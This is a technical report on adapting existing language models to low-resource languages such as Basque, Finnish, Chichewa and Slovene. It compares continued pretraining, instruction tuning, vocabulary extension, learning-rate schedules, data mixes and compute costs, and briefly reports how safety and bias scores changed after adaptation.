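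The instruction-only model unsurprisingly lacked local knowledge, since its training answers came from a model that lacked it too. The result applies to translated and machine-written instruction data, which is what most small languages have. It doesn't show that fine-tuning can't teach local facts. Varied questions and answers about Basque history might well have taught them, given how well such data worked in the English experiments on invented companies. The amounts of training data were also unequal, with seven times as many tokens of Basque text as of Basque instructions.

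Text alone and instructions alone gave similar scores in the arena, and the two together did much better. The text-only model had far more knowledge of the Basque Country than the instruction-only model, but people only slightly preferred its answers, probably because training only on documents had weakened its ability to answer requests. Adding English instructions to the Basque text raised the arena score from 942 to 1,038. Adding Basque instructions instead gave 1,050, a difference within the margin of error. A developer with enough text in the target language may therefore not need to translate any instructions.

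Sainz and colleagues report that Basque text adds up to 12 points of accuracy and over 300 arena points when a model has had no other Basque data. They got these figures by comparing Meta's original model with one trained on Basque text and English instructions, which averaged 64.2% on the benchmarks. Nearly all of the accuracy gain came from the text, but in the arena the text alone added 220 points and the English instructions added the other 96.

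### New facts or better reading?

The model trained on Basque text and English instructions improved on every Basque test. Its scores rose by 22 points on grammar, 20 on local knowledge and 19 on official Basque proficiency exams, but only 7.5 on general knowledge and 6 on reading comprehension (Belebele).

A higher score on Basque questions could mean that the model had learned new facts, or only that it read the questions better. The researchers also asked the knowledge questions in English, which the model could already read well:

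| Knowledge | Basque, before | Basque, after | English, before | English, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 67.1% | 74.6% | 77.5% | 77.4% |
| Local | 45.0% | 65.2% | 50.5% | 62.0% |

The model's general knowledge in English did not change, so its improvement in Basque must have come mostly from better access to facts it already had. Its Basque score ended up close to its English one.

Scores on local knowledge also rose in English, by 11.5 points. Better Basque can't explain that gain, so the model had learned new facts from Basque documents and could use some of them in English. The rest of the 20-point gain in Basque may come from reading Basque better, or from facts that the model could recall only in Basque.

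The base model showed the same pattern without any instruction data. After continued pretraining on Basque, its score on the English questions rose from 75.6% to 76.1% for general knowledge and from 49.1% to 61.7% for local knowledge. This is strong evidence that plain text adds local facts, although multiple-choice questions can overstate what a model knows.

### Why the Chinese experiments found so little new knowledge

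The exams on which Zhao, Zhang and colleagues saw little benefit from Chinese text mostly tested general knowledge, and the Basque results for general knowledge largely agree with theirs. Basque text left general knowledge in English unchanged. On a small set of exam questions that people had translated from English, text alone raised the Basque score only from 50.4% to 51.9%. Scores rose much more on exam questions originally written in Basque, from 46.2% to 55.1%.

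The two studies also got different results for answer quality. Plain text hardly changed the grades of the Chinese models trained on nearly a million instruction examples. In the Basque study, with about as many examples, adding plain text improved the arena score by 132 points, which corresponds to winning 58% of comparisons under the study's formula.

Part of the explanation may be that the Chinese study used a fixed set of tasks, while Basque speakers asked about whatever they liked. A model's arena rank closely followed its score on local knowledge, even when the researchers tested that knowledge in English. They suggest that people were asking about Basque culture. People comparing two answers side by side may also notice differences in fluency that grades don't show when most are near the maximum.

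An analysis of Japanese models points the same way. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, compared the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with Swallow, a version that other developers had given continued pretraining on Japanese followed by instruction tuning:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Swallow 8B |
|---|---|---|
| School math in Japanese | 53.2% | 60.0% |
| Translated exam questions in Japanese | 28.7% | 36.2% |
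| Japanese culture (NIILC) | 30.7% | 58.3% |
| Japanese culture (part of JMMLU) | 71.6% | 85.7% |
| Japanese culture (JAQKET) | 27.5% | 65.5% |

They then plotted the scores of many models against training compute, measured as parameters times tokens. Scores on math and translated exams rose with the logarithm of total training compute, whatever the language of the text. Scores on Japanese culture rose with the logarithm of the compute used on Japanese text alone.

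For a model of fixed size, both trends have the form

$$\text{score} \approx a + b\,\log_{10}(\text{training tokens})$$

where $b$ is the gain from ten times as many tokens. LLaMA 7B had read about a trillion tokens, so another 100 billion multiplied its total by only 1.1. If the trend held for LLaMA, its scores on general exams should have risen by just $0.04b$. Now suppose that one billion of the original tokens were Chinese. The same 100 billion tokens would multiply the amount of Chinese by 101, and scores on Chinese culture should rise by about $2b$. On this account, the Chinese study's exams were a poor place to look for the benefit of Chinese text.

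The trends are loose, though, accounting for about 60% of the variation in scores, and the models came from different developers who trained them in different ways. Takase and Honda also had to estimate how much Japanese text most models were trained on, which they did by having each model generate random text and counting how much of it was in each language. Some models didn't fit the pattern. For example, one 32B model with continued pretraining on Japanese did slightly worse than its base model on two of the three culture tests.

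### Does the order matter?

Developers usually teach a base model the language first and then teach it to follow instructions. Sainz and colleagues compared this with two alternatives, training a base model on everything at once and starting from Meta's instruction-tuned model. Each cell gives the average on the Basque benchmarks and then the arena score:

| Approach | English instructions | Basque instructions | Both |
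|---|---|---|---|
| Basque text first, then instructions | 60.9% / 1,005 | 59.5% / 991 | 61.0% / 1,008 |
| Text and instructions together | 60.9% / 1,017 | 59.0% / 985 | 61.2% / 1,025 |
| Text and instructions together, starting from the instruction-tuned model | 64.2% / 1,038 | 63.7% / 1,050 | 64.2% / 1,050 |

Teaching the language first made no clear difference. Training the Basque-trained base model on the same Basque text again alongside the instructions did not help either. With English instructions, repeating the text lowered the model's Belebele score from 72.2% to 61.2%.

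Starting from Meta's instruction-tuned model worked better than starting from the base model with every set of instructions. The advantage was larger in comprehension than in the local knowledge and grammar that the Basque text had taught. With instructions in both languages, the instruction-tuned model scored 83.0% on Belebele, a reading comprehension test, while the base model trained on the same data scored 74.9%. On local knowledge, the scores were 65.6% and 63.8%, and on grammar they were almost equal.

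This is a good reason to start from an instruction-tuned model, but it isn't clean evidence about whether instruction training should come before or after the Basque text. Meta had given its model much more elaborate training before the experiment began. The base models had only the one million examples that Meta's model had written, which may be a poor substitute. A real test of order would give every model the same instruction training, before the Basque text for some models and after it for others.

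If order matters little, developers may be able to train the two abilities separately and combine them afterwards. Valero, Ribalta i Albado and colleagues (2026), in *Merge and Conquer*, tried this for Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish by adding together the changes that two kinds of training had made to the same base model:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + w_1(\theta_{\text{language}} - \theta_{\text{base}}) + w_2(\theta_{\text{instruct}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

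Here each $\theta$ stands for all the weights of a model, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ set how much of each change to keep. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 after training on Basque and 0.48 after instruction tuning. With $w_1$ and $w_2$ both 1, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.51. The method needs no instruction data in the target language. When a better instruction-tuned version of the same base model comes out, developers can merge it with the model they already trained on the new language instead of training again. Valero and colleagues report that the merged models followed instructions in the new languages and were competitive with conventionally trained ones while requiring much less computation.

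### The 70B model

Sainz and colleagues also trained the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on Basque text and English instructions. Its score rose from 53.5% to 77.7% on local knowledge and from 43.6% to 68.0% on the proficiency exams, but only from 83.5% to 87.4% on general knowledge. Before this training, the 70B model was well ahead of the 8B model trained on Basque text in math and reading comprehension, but it did worse on local knowledge and the proficiency exams, where being nearly nine times as large did not make up for the missing Basque text.

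In the arena, the Basque 70B model scored 1,141, compared with 1,153 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1,188 for GPT-4o, two leading commercial models of 2024. People rated the quality of its Basque about as highly as theirs. On local knowledge, it scored 77.7%, between GPT-4o at 74.8% and Claude at 80.5%. The original 70B model was not in the arena, so the results don't show how much of the Basque model's high rank came from the Basque text.

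### Safety and bias

Meta had trained its instruction-tuned models to refuse dangerous requests and avoid stereotypes. To test whether the effects of this training remained, Sainz and colleagues wrote 50 requests in Basque and English, some unsafe and others harmless but similar-looking. Three people checked the answers. The researchers also used BBQ, a bias test in which a model has to choose the correct answer to questions that invite a stereotype.

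| Model | Unsafe answers, Basque | Unsafe answers, English | Bias test, Basque | Bias test, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B instruction-tuned, original | 8% | 4% | 71.0% | 87.7% |
| 8B instruction-tuned, after Basque training | 24% | 16% | 70.8% | 87.1% |
| 8B base, after Basque training | 44% | 20% | 51.7% | 72.4% |
| 70B instruction-tuned, original | 20% | 8% | 84.9% | 95.3% |
| 70B instruction-tuned, after Basque training | 4% | 4% | 85.3% | 94.4% |

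"Basque training" here means training on Basque text and English instructions. The models that started from Meta's instruction-tuned versions kept almost all their resistance to bias, and the 8B model in this group was much safer in Basque than the one built on the base model. Only one model refused any of the harmless requests.

The 8B instruction-tuned model did give more unsafe answers after Basque training. Sainz and colleagues explain the original model's low rate of unsafe answers in Basque by its poor grasp of the language, which led to muddled but harmless replies. That can't explain the rise in English from 4% to 16%, but the sample is very small. Every rate is a multiple of 4%, which suggests about 25 unsafe requests, so the English rise would be three more unsafe answers. The test is enough to show that safety training partly carries over to a new language, but too small to show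 whether Basque training harms or improves safety.

### When the benefit of plain text stays hidden

A model may learn something from plain text that shows up only after fine-tuning. Sun and Dredze (2024) demonstrated this in *Amuro & Char* with OLMo-1B, an English model. They took several released copies of the model, saved at different points in its pretraining, and tested each one before and after fine-tuning it.

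On some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, all the copies did equally badly before fine-tuning, however long their pretraining had been, but the later copies did much better afterward. Fine-tuning raised the average score by 6 points for the copy saved after 1,000 steps, 15 points after 18,000 steps and 29 points after 342,000 steps. Beyond that, the gain stayed between 26 and 30 points. Pretraining had evidently taught the model something useful that improved its scores only after fine-tuning. On tasks the model had already learned to do during pretraining, fine-tuning never added more than about 5 points.

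The experiment used a small model, English tasks and ordinary pretraining, so it supports only an analogy with learning a new language. The Basque arena results fit that analogy. English-only instructions added 96 points to the arena score of the model trained on Basque text, but only 1.5 points to its benchmark average.

The choice of fine-tuning data can matter a lot. GaMS-9B-Instruct and GaMS-9B-Instruct-Nemotron are Slovene models from the University of Ljubljana, built on Google's Gemma models. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (Vreš, Arčon and colleagues, 2026) reports that they differ only in their fine-tuning data. GaMS-9B-Instruct ranked among the worst models in a Slovene arena, while GaMS-9B-Instruct-Nemotron was fourth in January 2026, ahead of GPT-4o.

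The University of Ljubljana's *Model Card for GaMS-9B-Instruct* describes continued pretraining on about 15.5 billion tokens, mostly Slovene and English, followed by fine-tuning on only about 25,000 examples. GaMS-Beta's *Model Card for GaMS-9B-Instruct-Nemotron* shows that the second model is the first with a further round of fine-tuning, on about 80,000 Slovene and 20,000 English examples. So the two share the same plain text, but the second, better model had about five times as many fine-tuning examples in total. The new examples were also of a different kind, with a much larger model answering real users' requests.

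Someone who tested only the first version might have concluded that the Slovene text had helped little. But the comparison doesn't show that the text was necessary, because nobody trained the original Gemma model on the same 100,000 examples.

A newer model, GaMS3-12B, had about nine times as much continued pretraining, roughly 140 billion tokens in Slovene, English and three related languages. After fine-tuning on some 200,000 examples, it won 61% of its decided arena comparisons, while Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B won 43%. Despite the extra text, it ranked slightly below the 9B Nemotron version, which won 64%. Vreš and colleagues attribute this to the newer model's Slovene sounding more like a machine translation. They had used machine-translated text in both continued pretraining and fine-tuning. The difference could also be chance, since there were only 95 votes on GaMS3 and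 129 on the older model.

Training on plain text before fine-tuning doesn't always help. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) tested continued pretraining on Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, before fine-tuning with a memory-saving form of LoRA. The effects on later tasks were mixed.

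## How is continued pretraining for a new language done, and what does it cost?

Developers take an existing model, train it on text in the new language mixed with other text, and then fine-tune it to follow instructions. The amount of text ranges from a few hundred million tokens to more than a hundred billion. For an 8B model, one pass over the 3.5 billion tokens of Basque described in the previous section takes about 70 times as much computation as fine-tuning on 100,000 examples. Training a 9B model from scratch on 10 trillion tokens takes about 3,000 times as much computation as that pass over the Basque text.

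Three recent projects worked with very different amounts of text. Poro 2, from AMD and the University of Turku, adapted Llama 3.1 to Finnish. Tucano 2, led from the University of Bonn, is a family of small Portuguese models. BYOL ("Bring Your Own Language"), from Microsoft, covers two languages with little text online, Māori and Chichewa (spoken in Malawi).

### Choosing a base model

In *Continued Pretraining*, a guide to how they built Poro 2, Zosa, Luoma and colleagues (2025) report that a model's existing English ability was the best predictor of how good it would become at Finnish. In their early experiments, Llama 3.1 8B adapted better to Finnish than multilingual models with weaker English.

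Earlier evidence points the same way, with a qualification. Tejaswi, Gupta and Choi (2024), in *Exploring Design Choices for Building Language-Specific LLMs*, adapted seven base models to some or all of four languages. The mainly English Llama 2 7B was very poor at Hindi at first. After about 200 million tokens of training in each language, it translated from English better than two multilingual models of similar size. The scores measure overlap with a human translation, out of 100:

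| Model | Hindi | Turkish | Arabic | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM 7.5B, multilingual | 18.1 | 16.8 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Bloom 7.1B, multilingual | 21.3 | 1.2 | 20.4 | 8.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, adapted to each language | 28.2 | 21.0 | 22.3 | 17.3 |
| Gemma 7B, not adapted | 32.3 | 26.6 | 27.0 | 18.1 |

Gemma 7B, which Google had trained on six trillion tokens, was still ahead in all four languages without adaptation, and further training barely improved it. A developer should therefore test the best available model before training another one. Although the adapted Llama 2 beat Bloom in translation, it scored lower on a test of facts in Hindi (44.5% to 47.2%).

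A model that was strong in English did not always adapt well to a new language. Phi-2, which was trained on highly curated English text, hardly improved in Tamil. Tejaswi and colleagues suggest that training on such narrow data makes a model harder to adapt, but Phi-2 was also much smaller than the other English models.

In *BYOL*, Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) instead chose a model by its existing ability in the target language. They had each candidate translate 1,250 English sentences into Chichewa and back, then compared the results with the originals. Gemma 3 scored 11.0 out of 100, compared with 3.3 for Qwen 3 and 3.1 for Llama 3.1. They did not train Qwen 3 or Llama 3.1, so their choice doesn't contradict the Finnish result. Existing ability may well matter more for Chichewa, which has too little training text to teach a model the language from almost nothing.

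### Counting tokens per word

The next step is to check how the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, handles the language. Most tokenizers can represent any language, because they fall back on bytes for characters missing from their vocabulary, but this can be inefficient. A Tamil character takes three bytes in the standard encoding, so a six-character word with none of its characters in the vocabulary would need 18 tokens, while a common English word needs one.

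Developers run a sample of text through the tokenizer and divide the number of tokens by the number of words. Llama 2's tokenizer produces 3.4 tokens per word on the Basque collection described earlier.

Hindi is a more extreme case. When Tejaswi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on Hindi, its translations averaged 154.5 tokens with the original vocabulary and 37.5 with about 50,000 added tokens. If the translations averaged 25 words, the model used 6.2 tokens per word with the original vocabulary and 1.5 with the larger one.

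The number of tokens per word affects both training and use. A billion words of Hindi would make 6.2 billion training tokens with the old vocabulary and 1.5 billion with the new one. A model that can read 8,192 tokens at a time would fit about 1,300 Hindi words with the old vocabulary and 5,500 with the new one. Models write one token at a time, so they also answer more slowly with the old vocabulary. In the experiment, the larger vocabulary raised the speed from 0.18 to 0.85 translations per second.

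### Extending the vocabulary

Tejaswi and colleagues extended vocabularies in four steps:

1. Train a new tokenizer on 300,000 documents in the target language.
2. Add the tokens that the model's vocabulary lacks.
3. Give each new token a starting vector, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model.
4. Continue pretraining, so that the model learns to use the new tokens.

The third step matters a great deal. The simplest good method averages the vectors of the old tokens that previously spelled the new one:

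$$E(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E(t_i)$$

Here $v$ is the new token, $t_1,\dots,t_n$ are the old tokens that spelled it, and $E$ gives a token's vector. If a Hindi word used to take five tokens, its new single token starts at the average of their vectors. After the same training, a model that started from averages scored 25.2 on translation into Hindi, compared with 17.8 for one that started from random vectors. Two more elaborate methods scored 24.3 and 24.6.

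In the Chinese experiments by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, a larger vocabulary made the model worse. Poor starting vectors for the new tokens could explain part of this. The language could too, since shorter token sequences had more potential benefit for Hindi than for Chinese. Tejaswi and colleagues also found that adding vocabulary lowered scores at first. Most models recovered within 200 million tokens of training, but Gemma 7B, which started with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, did not.

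The right number of new tokens depends on the amount of training text. With 100,000 Hindi documents, adding 10,000 tokens worked about as well as adding 50,000 (translation scores of 25.2 and 25.0). With 200,000 documents, the larger vocabulary scored slightly higher (27.9 to 27.3). Adding 50,000 tokens also adds about 400 million parameters to the model, because each one adds two vectors of 4,096 numbers, one for input and one for output.

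The translation tests probably exaggerate how much new vocabulary improves quality. Tejaswi and colleagues cut off every translation at 200 tokens. With the original vocabulary, the Tamil translations averaged 192 tokens, so many must have stopped mid-sentence. The new vocabulary still increases speed and reduces training cost.

Developers still disagree about whether to replace the tokenizer. Poro 2 kept Llama 3.1's tokenizer, although one built for Finnish would have been more efficient. For Tucano 2, Corrêa, Sen and colleagues transplanted a new tokenizer into existing Qwen models before continuing pretraining (*Tucano 2 Cool*, 2026).

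### Collecting and cleaning text

For languages with plenty of text, cleaning can matter more than volume. Zosa and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B separately on the Finnish parts of three public web collections, for one pass each. The largest, HPLT v2 (61 billion tokens), gave the weakest results, and FineWeb2 (50 billion) gave the best. Training on a 44-billion-token collection two or three times did not reliably improve the model's Finnish, and its English got steadily worse. Adding pairs of Finnish and English sentences improved only translation, and only slightly.

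To clean Portuguese text, Corrêa and colleagues used a larger model, the 32B version of Qwen 2.5, to grade 700,000 documents for educational value and toxicity, then trained small classifiers to predict those grades. The classifiers needed little enough compute to run on the whole collection of 372 million documents, or about 320 billion tokens. The researchers added 9.3 billion tokens of synthetic text generated by Qwen models to fill gaps in the subjects covered. Test models trained on educational and synthetic text did substantially better than models trained on the less educational web pages.

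An earlier Portuguese project supports this. Corrêa and colleagues describe two versions of Curió-7B, made by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 7B on either about 150 billion tokens of general web text or about 20 billion tokens selected for education and science. The second version did better on Portuguese benchmarks. However, benchmarks often resemble school exams, and a filter for educational text may discard the everyday writing that contains much local knowledge.

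### What to do when there is little text

BYOL's final training mix for Chichewa had only 433 million tokens, in three equal parts. The first was Chichewa text from the web, which GPT-5 had rewritten to remove errors and improve its structure. The second was English educational text, also rewritten by a model. The third was similar English text, machine-translated into Chichewa.

To see what each part contributed, Zamir and colleagues trained the 4B Gemma 3 base model on four versions of the data. The scores are averages over a dozen tests in Chichewa and a similar set in English:

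| Training text | Chichewa | English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.95 | 65.17 |
| Raw Chichewa | 48.77 | 64.58 |
| Rewritten Chichewa | 49.44 | 65.24 |
| Rewritten Chichewa and English | 49.60 | 65.37 |
| Rewritten Chichewa and English, plus English translated into Chichewa | 51.82 | 65.29 |

Raw text alone gave 8.8 of the 11.9 points gained. Rewriting it added 0.7, English added 0.2, and the translated text added 2.2. A developer who can't afford rewriting or translation could therefore get about three quarters of the gain from a modest amount of ordinary web text.

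The gain from adding translated text is hard to interpret, partly because it doubled the amount of Chichewa, and the model may have benefited from more text of any kind. Azure's translation system also translated both the added text and most of the test questions, which were originally in English, so practice with that system's style of Chichewa could have raised the scores. The complete mix raised accuracy by 18 points on a machine-translated set of easy science questions, but by only 4.5 points on exam questions and 7 on reading comprehension, both translated by professionals. These are different tests, so the comparison is only suggestive. The model's translations into Chichewa, scored against human translations, improved from 2.2 to 12.8 out of 100.

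None of these tests was designed to measure knowledge of Malawi. Text translated from English supplies vocabulary and grammar, but it contains few local facts of the kind that native text added in the Basque experiment. The real Chichewa documents are probably the only useful source of such facts in the mix.

LoRA would have been a poor way to save money here. It raised the Chichewa average to only 43.6 with a rank of 64 and 49.6 with a rank of 512, compared with 51.8 when all the weights were trained. LoRA's limited capacity apparently matters even with a few hundred million tokens.

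Zamir and colleagues recommend continued pretraining for languages with between 5 million and 2 billion words of web text. For languages with less text, they recommend translating each request into English, having a model answer it, and translating the answer back. They tested only the translation into English, using a system they had built for Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada. Translating exam questions this way raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 14.6 points.

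They consider light fine-tuning sufficient above 2 billion words. Poro 2 is evidence against this limit. Its 50 billion tokens of Finnish web text must contain well over 2 billion words, and continued pretraining still improved Llama 3.1 8B by almost 11 points. The limit may suit newer multilingual models better, since they have already trained on much of that text.

### Raising the learning rate again

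Pretraining usually starts with a high learning rate and finishes with a low one, often a tenth of the peak. If developers simply carry on at the low rate, the model learns the new language slowly. They therefore "re-warm" the rate, raising it over a short period, and then lower it again. A common schedule for the second part follows a cosine curve:

$$\eta(s) = \eta_{\min} + \frac{\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min}}{2}\,\big(1+\cos(\pi s)\big)$$

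where $s$ runs from 0 at the peak to 1 at the end of training. With a peak of 0.0003 and a minimum of 0.00003, the rate is 0.00026 a quarter of the way through, 0.000165 at the halfway point and 0.00007 at three quarters. The model makes large changes early and small corrections late.

The main controlled study is by Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*. They trained a 405M model on 300 billion tokens of English, then on 200 billion tokens of German. Keeping the learning rate at the low value it had reached by the end of English training preserved the most English but taught the least German. Raising the rate again (re-warming) and then lowering it taught more German but caused more forgetting of English, and a higher peak rate strengthened both effects. Varying the length of the warm-up from 0 to 2% of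 training made no lasting difference.

They also compared this approach with training a model from scratch, using loss on held-out text, where lower is better. Before it was trained on any German, the English model had a loss of 2.17 on English.

| Training | New training tokens | English loss | German loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| German only, from scratch | 200 billion | 3.97 | 1.17 |
| English model, then German | 200 billion | 3.56 | 1.11 |
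| English model, then German with 25% English replay | 200 billion | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| English and German together, from scratch | 500 billion | 2.26 | 1.25 |

Starting from the English model gave a lower German loss than starting from scratch with the same amount of German, so something learned from English carried over. With replay, the model matched the average loss of full retraining using 40% as many new tokens.

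Ibrahim and colleagues ran the German test only on the small model. Their 10B model moved from one English collection to a newer one, a much milder change, and re-warming with 5% replay gave an average loss within 0.02 of full retraining's. The small model scored near chance on most German benchmarks, so the evidence for German is mainly its loss, and the researchers did not check whether the German test text also appeared in the training text.

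Re-warming the learning rate does some damage even when the data stays the same. When Ibrahim and colleagues re-warmed the rate and continued training on the same English collection, the loss rose by about 0.1 at first and recovered slowly. They propose a schedule that holds the rate at a moderate level indefinitely and lowers it only when the developers want a finished model. This schedule worked as well as the cosine schedule in pretraining, but they did not test it on a change of language.

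The Finnish project also used re-warming, on much larger models, with peak learning rates of 0.0003 for the 8B model and 0.00015 for the 70B. The highest rate that Zosa and colleagues tried worked best for the 8B model. BYOL's peak was only 0.00002, with four passes over a small dataset. No experiment compares the two approaches on the same language.

### Training and then fine-tuning: the Finnish case

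Poro 2's developers trained both Llama 3.1 base models on 165 billion tokens, of which 30% were Finnish, 30% English, 30% program code and 10% mathematics. They used AMD MI250X chips on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland. These are the average scores on five kinds of test in each language:

| Model | Finnish, before | Finnish, after | English, before | English, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 39.2 | 50.0 | 67.0 | 61.5 |
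| 70B | 60.3 | 64.2 | 73.3 | 73.8 |

Most of the 8B model's decline on the English tests was in mathematics. The Finnish tests are translations of the English ones, so, like the Chichewa tests, they mostly measure general knowledge and reasoning.

Zosa and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for two passes over 1.4 million examples, about half in Finnish. They had translated the Finnish requests from English, but Llama 3.3 70B wrote the answers directly in Finnish. A final round of preference tuning trained the models on pairs of better and worse answers. On three tests of conversation and instruction-following in Finnish, the averages were:

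| Model size | Meta's instruction-tuned model | Poro 2, fine-tuned | Poro 2, after preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B (compared with Llama 3.1) | 30.1 | 46.9 | 54.3 |
| 70B (compared with Llama 3.3) | 57.2 | 57.6 | 63.5 |

After fine-tuning, the 70B model performed about as well as the model that had written its training answers. Preference tuning improved it further, even though all the preference data was in English. A bilingual version of that data had worked no better in trials. Similarly, English instructions had been nearly as useful as Basque ones in the Basque experiment.

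In direct comparisons in Finnish judged by GPT-4o, the finished 8B model won 85% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B and 51% against Llama 3.3 70B. Some of its advantage over Llama 3.1 8B may come from answering in the right language, because two of the three tests penalized any answer that wasn't in Finnish. The developers also didn't fine-tune the original Llama on the same 1.4 million examples, so the results show that the whole procedure works, but not how much of the improvement in conversation came from training on plain text.

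BYOL used a different final step. After fine-tuning its Chichewa model, it merged the model's weights with those of Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 3, using the kind of addition described in the previous section. The merged 4B model averaged 50.9 on Chichewa tests, compared with 36.9 for Google's 4B model and 49.9 for its 27B model. The Māori version averaged 48.4, compared with 37.0 and 45.5 for the same two Google models.

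### The cost in computation

A standard estimate of the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model is

$$C = 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens processed, counting repeats. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about two operations to make its prediction. It takes about four more to work out how the parameters should change.

Fine-tuning an 8B model on 100,000 examples of 500 tokens each processes 50 million tokens, which takes 6 × 8 billion × 50 million, or $2.4 \times 10^{18}$, operations. Training the same model on one pass over 3.5 billion tokens of Basque takes $1.7 \times 10^{20}$ operations.

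Timings from Tejaswi and colleagues help turn these numbers into days. They trained 7B models on about 200 million tokens, or some $8 \times 10^{18}$ operations, in 18 hours on four Nvidia A40 chips. This works out at about $3 \times 10^{13}$ operations per second for each chip. At that speed, the same four chips would need:

| Training | Tokens processed | Operations | Time on four A40s |
|---|---|---|---|
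| Fine-tuning an 8B model on 100,000 examples | 50 million | $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ | 5 hours |
| BYOL 4B, Chichewa text, four passes | 1.7 billion | $4.2 \times 10^{19}$ | 4 days |
| An 8B model, Basque text, one pass | 3.5 billion | $1.7 \times 10^{20}$ | 16 days |
| Poro 2 8B | 165 billion | $7.9 \times 10^{21}$ | 2 years |
| Poro 2 70B | 165 billion | $6.9 \times 10^{22}$ | 18 years |
| Prelude 9B, trained from scratch | 10 trillion | $5.4 \times 10^{23}$ | 140 years |

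Real projects use many more and faster chips, and the largest of these models would not fit on four A40s, so the ratios matter more than the absolute figures. A university department can carry out continued pretraining for a language with little text, but it cannot train a competitive model from scratch.

Tucano's developers faced the same pressure to build on existing models. They trained the first generation from scratch on Portuguese and matched or beat multilingual models of similar size. Since then, Alibaba has trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, more than 100 times the size of the Portuguese collection for Tucano 2. For this second generation, Corrêa and colleagues trained only a 0.6B model from scratch and built the other three, of up to 3.7B, on Qwen. They report that the new models outperform multilingual models of similar size on several Portuguese benchmarks.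 With a large enough budget, training from scratch can still produce a better model.

By the same formula, LoRA saves less compute than you might expect from its small number of trained weights, because the model still has to make every prediction and pass the error back through all its layers. LoRA mainly avoids calculating changes to the frozen weights, which takes about two of the six operations. This should reduce training compute by a factor of about 1.5, which is what Tejaswi and colleagues found. They still trained all the weights, because LoRA gave much worse results.

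Fine-tuning can account for a substantial share of the computation. BYOL's fine-tuning set for Chichewa had 439 million tokens, slightly more than its continued pretraining text. Fine-tuning made two passes over its data and continued pretraining made four, so fine-tuning took about half as much computation.

The training formula also leaves out the computation used to make the data. For Poro 2, Llama 3.3 70B generated up to 64 answers to each of about 1.35 million requests, and the developers kept the best. Generating a token takes about $2N$ operations. If every request got 64 answers of 500 tokens, generating them took about $6 \times 10^{21}$ operations, three quarters as many as the 8B model's continued pretraining. Fine-tuning the 8B model on the selected answers would have taken about one hundredth as many operations as generating all the answers.

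## How does the mix of languages in the training data change the result?

Adding some English to continued pretraining usually makes a model better at tasks in the new language, even when that means training on less text in that language. The benefit is largest when the base model barely knows the language, and it nearly disappeared with one stronger base model. Code, mathematics and machine-translated documents can also help, mainly on tests of reasoning.

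The result depends on the language mix in both the original pretraining and the continued pretraining. The base model's developers have already fixed the first, but whoever adapts the model chooses the second. In original pretraining, a moderate amount of English seems to do little harm to other languages. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) varied the share of English in a fixed amount of training text for a 1.1B model. The loss on other languages stayed fairly stable until English reached about 40%.

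### English in continued pretraining

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) trained four base models on Basque, and one of them also on Arabic and Indonesian. Less than 0.005% of Llama 2's original training text was Basque or Arabic, and 0.03% was Indonesian. Each model trained for 10,000 steps, or about 10.5 billion tokens, either on the new language alone or on a mix containing 20% English.

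The researchers measured perplexity in the new language and accuracy on multiple-choice questions originally written in it. They also built a test of how well the model learns from examples in the prompt, using tasks that require no knowledge of any language. For example, a prompt might contain "85, 24, 63: 85" and two more solved lines, and the model has to infer that it should pick the largest number.

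| Base model and language | Perplexity (with / without English) | Question accuracy (before / with / without) | List puzzles (before / with / without) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Basque | 3.35 / 3.58 | 27.4% / 34.1% / 28.9% | 44.7% / 43.4% / 20.1% |
| Llama 2 13B, Basque | 2.82 / 2.79 | 29.5% / 42.5% / 35.2% | 49.2% / 47.8% / 29.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Basque | 1.73 / 1.82 | 42.3% / 55.8% / 54.8% | 41.3% / 42.0% / 41.2% |
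| Gemma 2 9B, Basque | 1.52 / 1.48 | 42.2% / 49.4% / 46.0% | 51.9% / 50.2% / 43.6% |
| Llama 2 7B, Arabic | 2.09 / 2.12 | 32.5% / 34.3% / 32.7% | 44.7% / 32.6% / 23.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, Indonesian | 3.25 / 3.05 | 26.7% / 30.8% / 26.9% | 44.7% / 30.8% / 27.3% |

Adding English to the training data made little difference to perplexity but raised question accuracy every time. The 7B model trained only on Basque predicted Basque text well but could hardly answer the Basque questions, on which guessing gives about 26% accuracy. A developer who tracked only perplexity would have missed this weakness.

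When the training data contained no English, the 7B model's puzzle score fell almost to zero in the first few steps, then recovered slowly to 20%. Picking a random item from each list would score about 31%, so the model must often have given answers that weren't on the list. Question accuracy diverged later, when the model trained with English gained 8 points between steps 2,000 and 4,000. The questions came with solved examples, so a model that has lost the ability to learn from examples may answer incorrectly even if it has the relevant knowledge.

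Elhady and colleagues attribute the loss to a sudden change in the weights. After 100 steps, the Basque-only model's weights had moved seven times as far from their starting values as those of the model also trained on English, and after 1,000 steps, 15 times as far. On this account, including English makes the switch to a new language less abrupt, which would explain why Llama 3.1, which already predicted Basque fairly well, gained only one point from the English data. Oddly, the Basque-only model reportedly moved further in its first ten steps than the other model did in all 10,000, although the learning rate was still close to zero.

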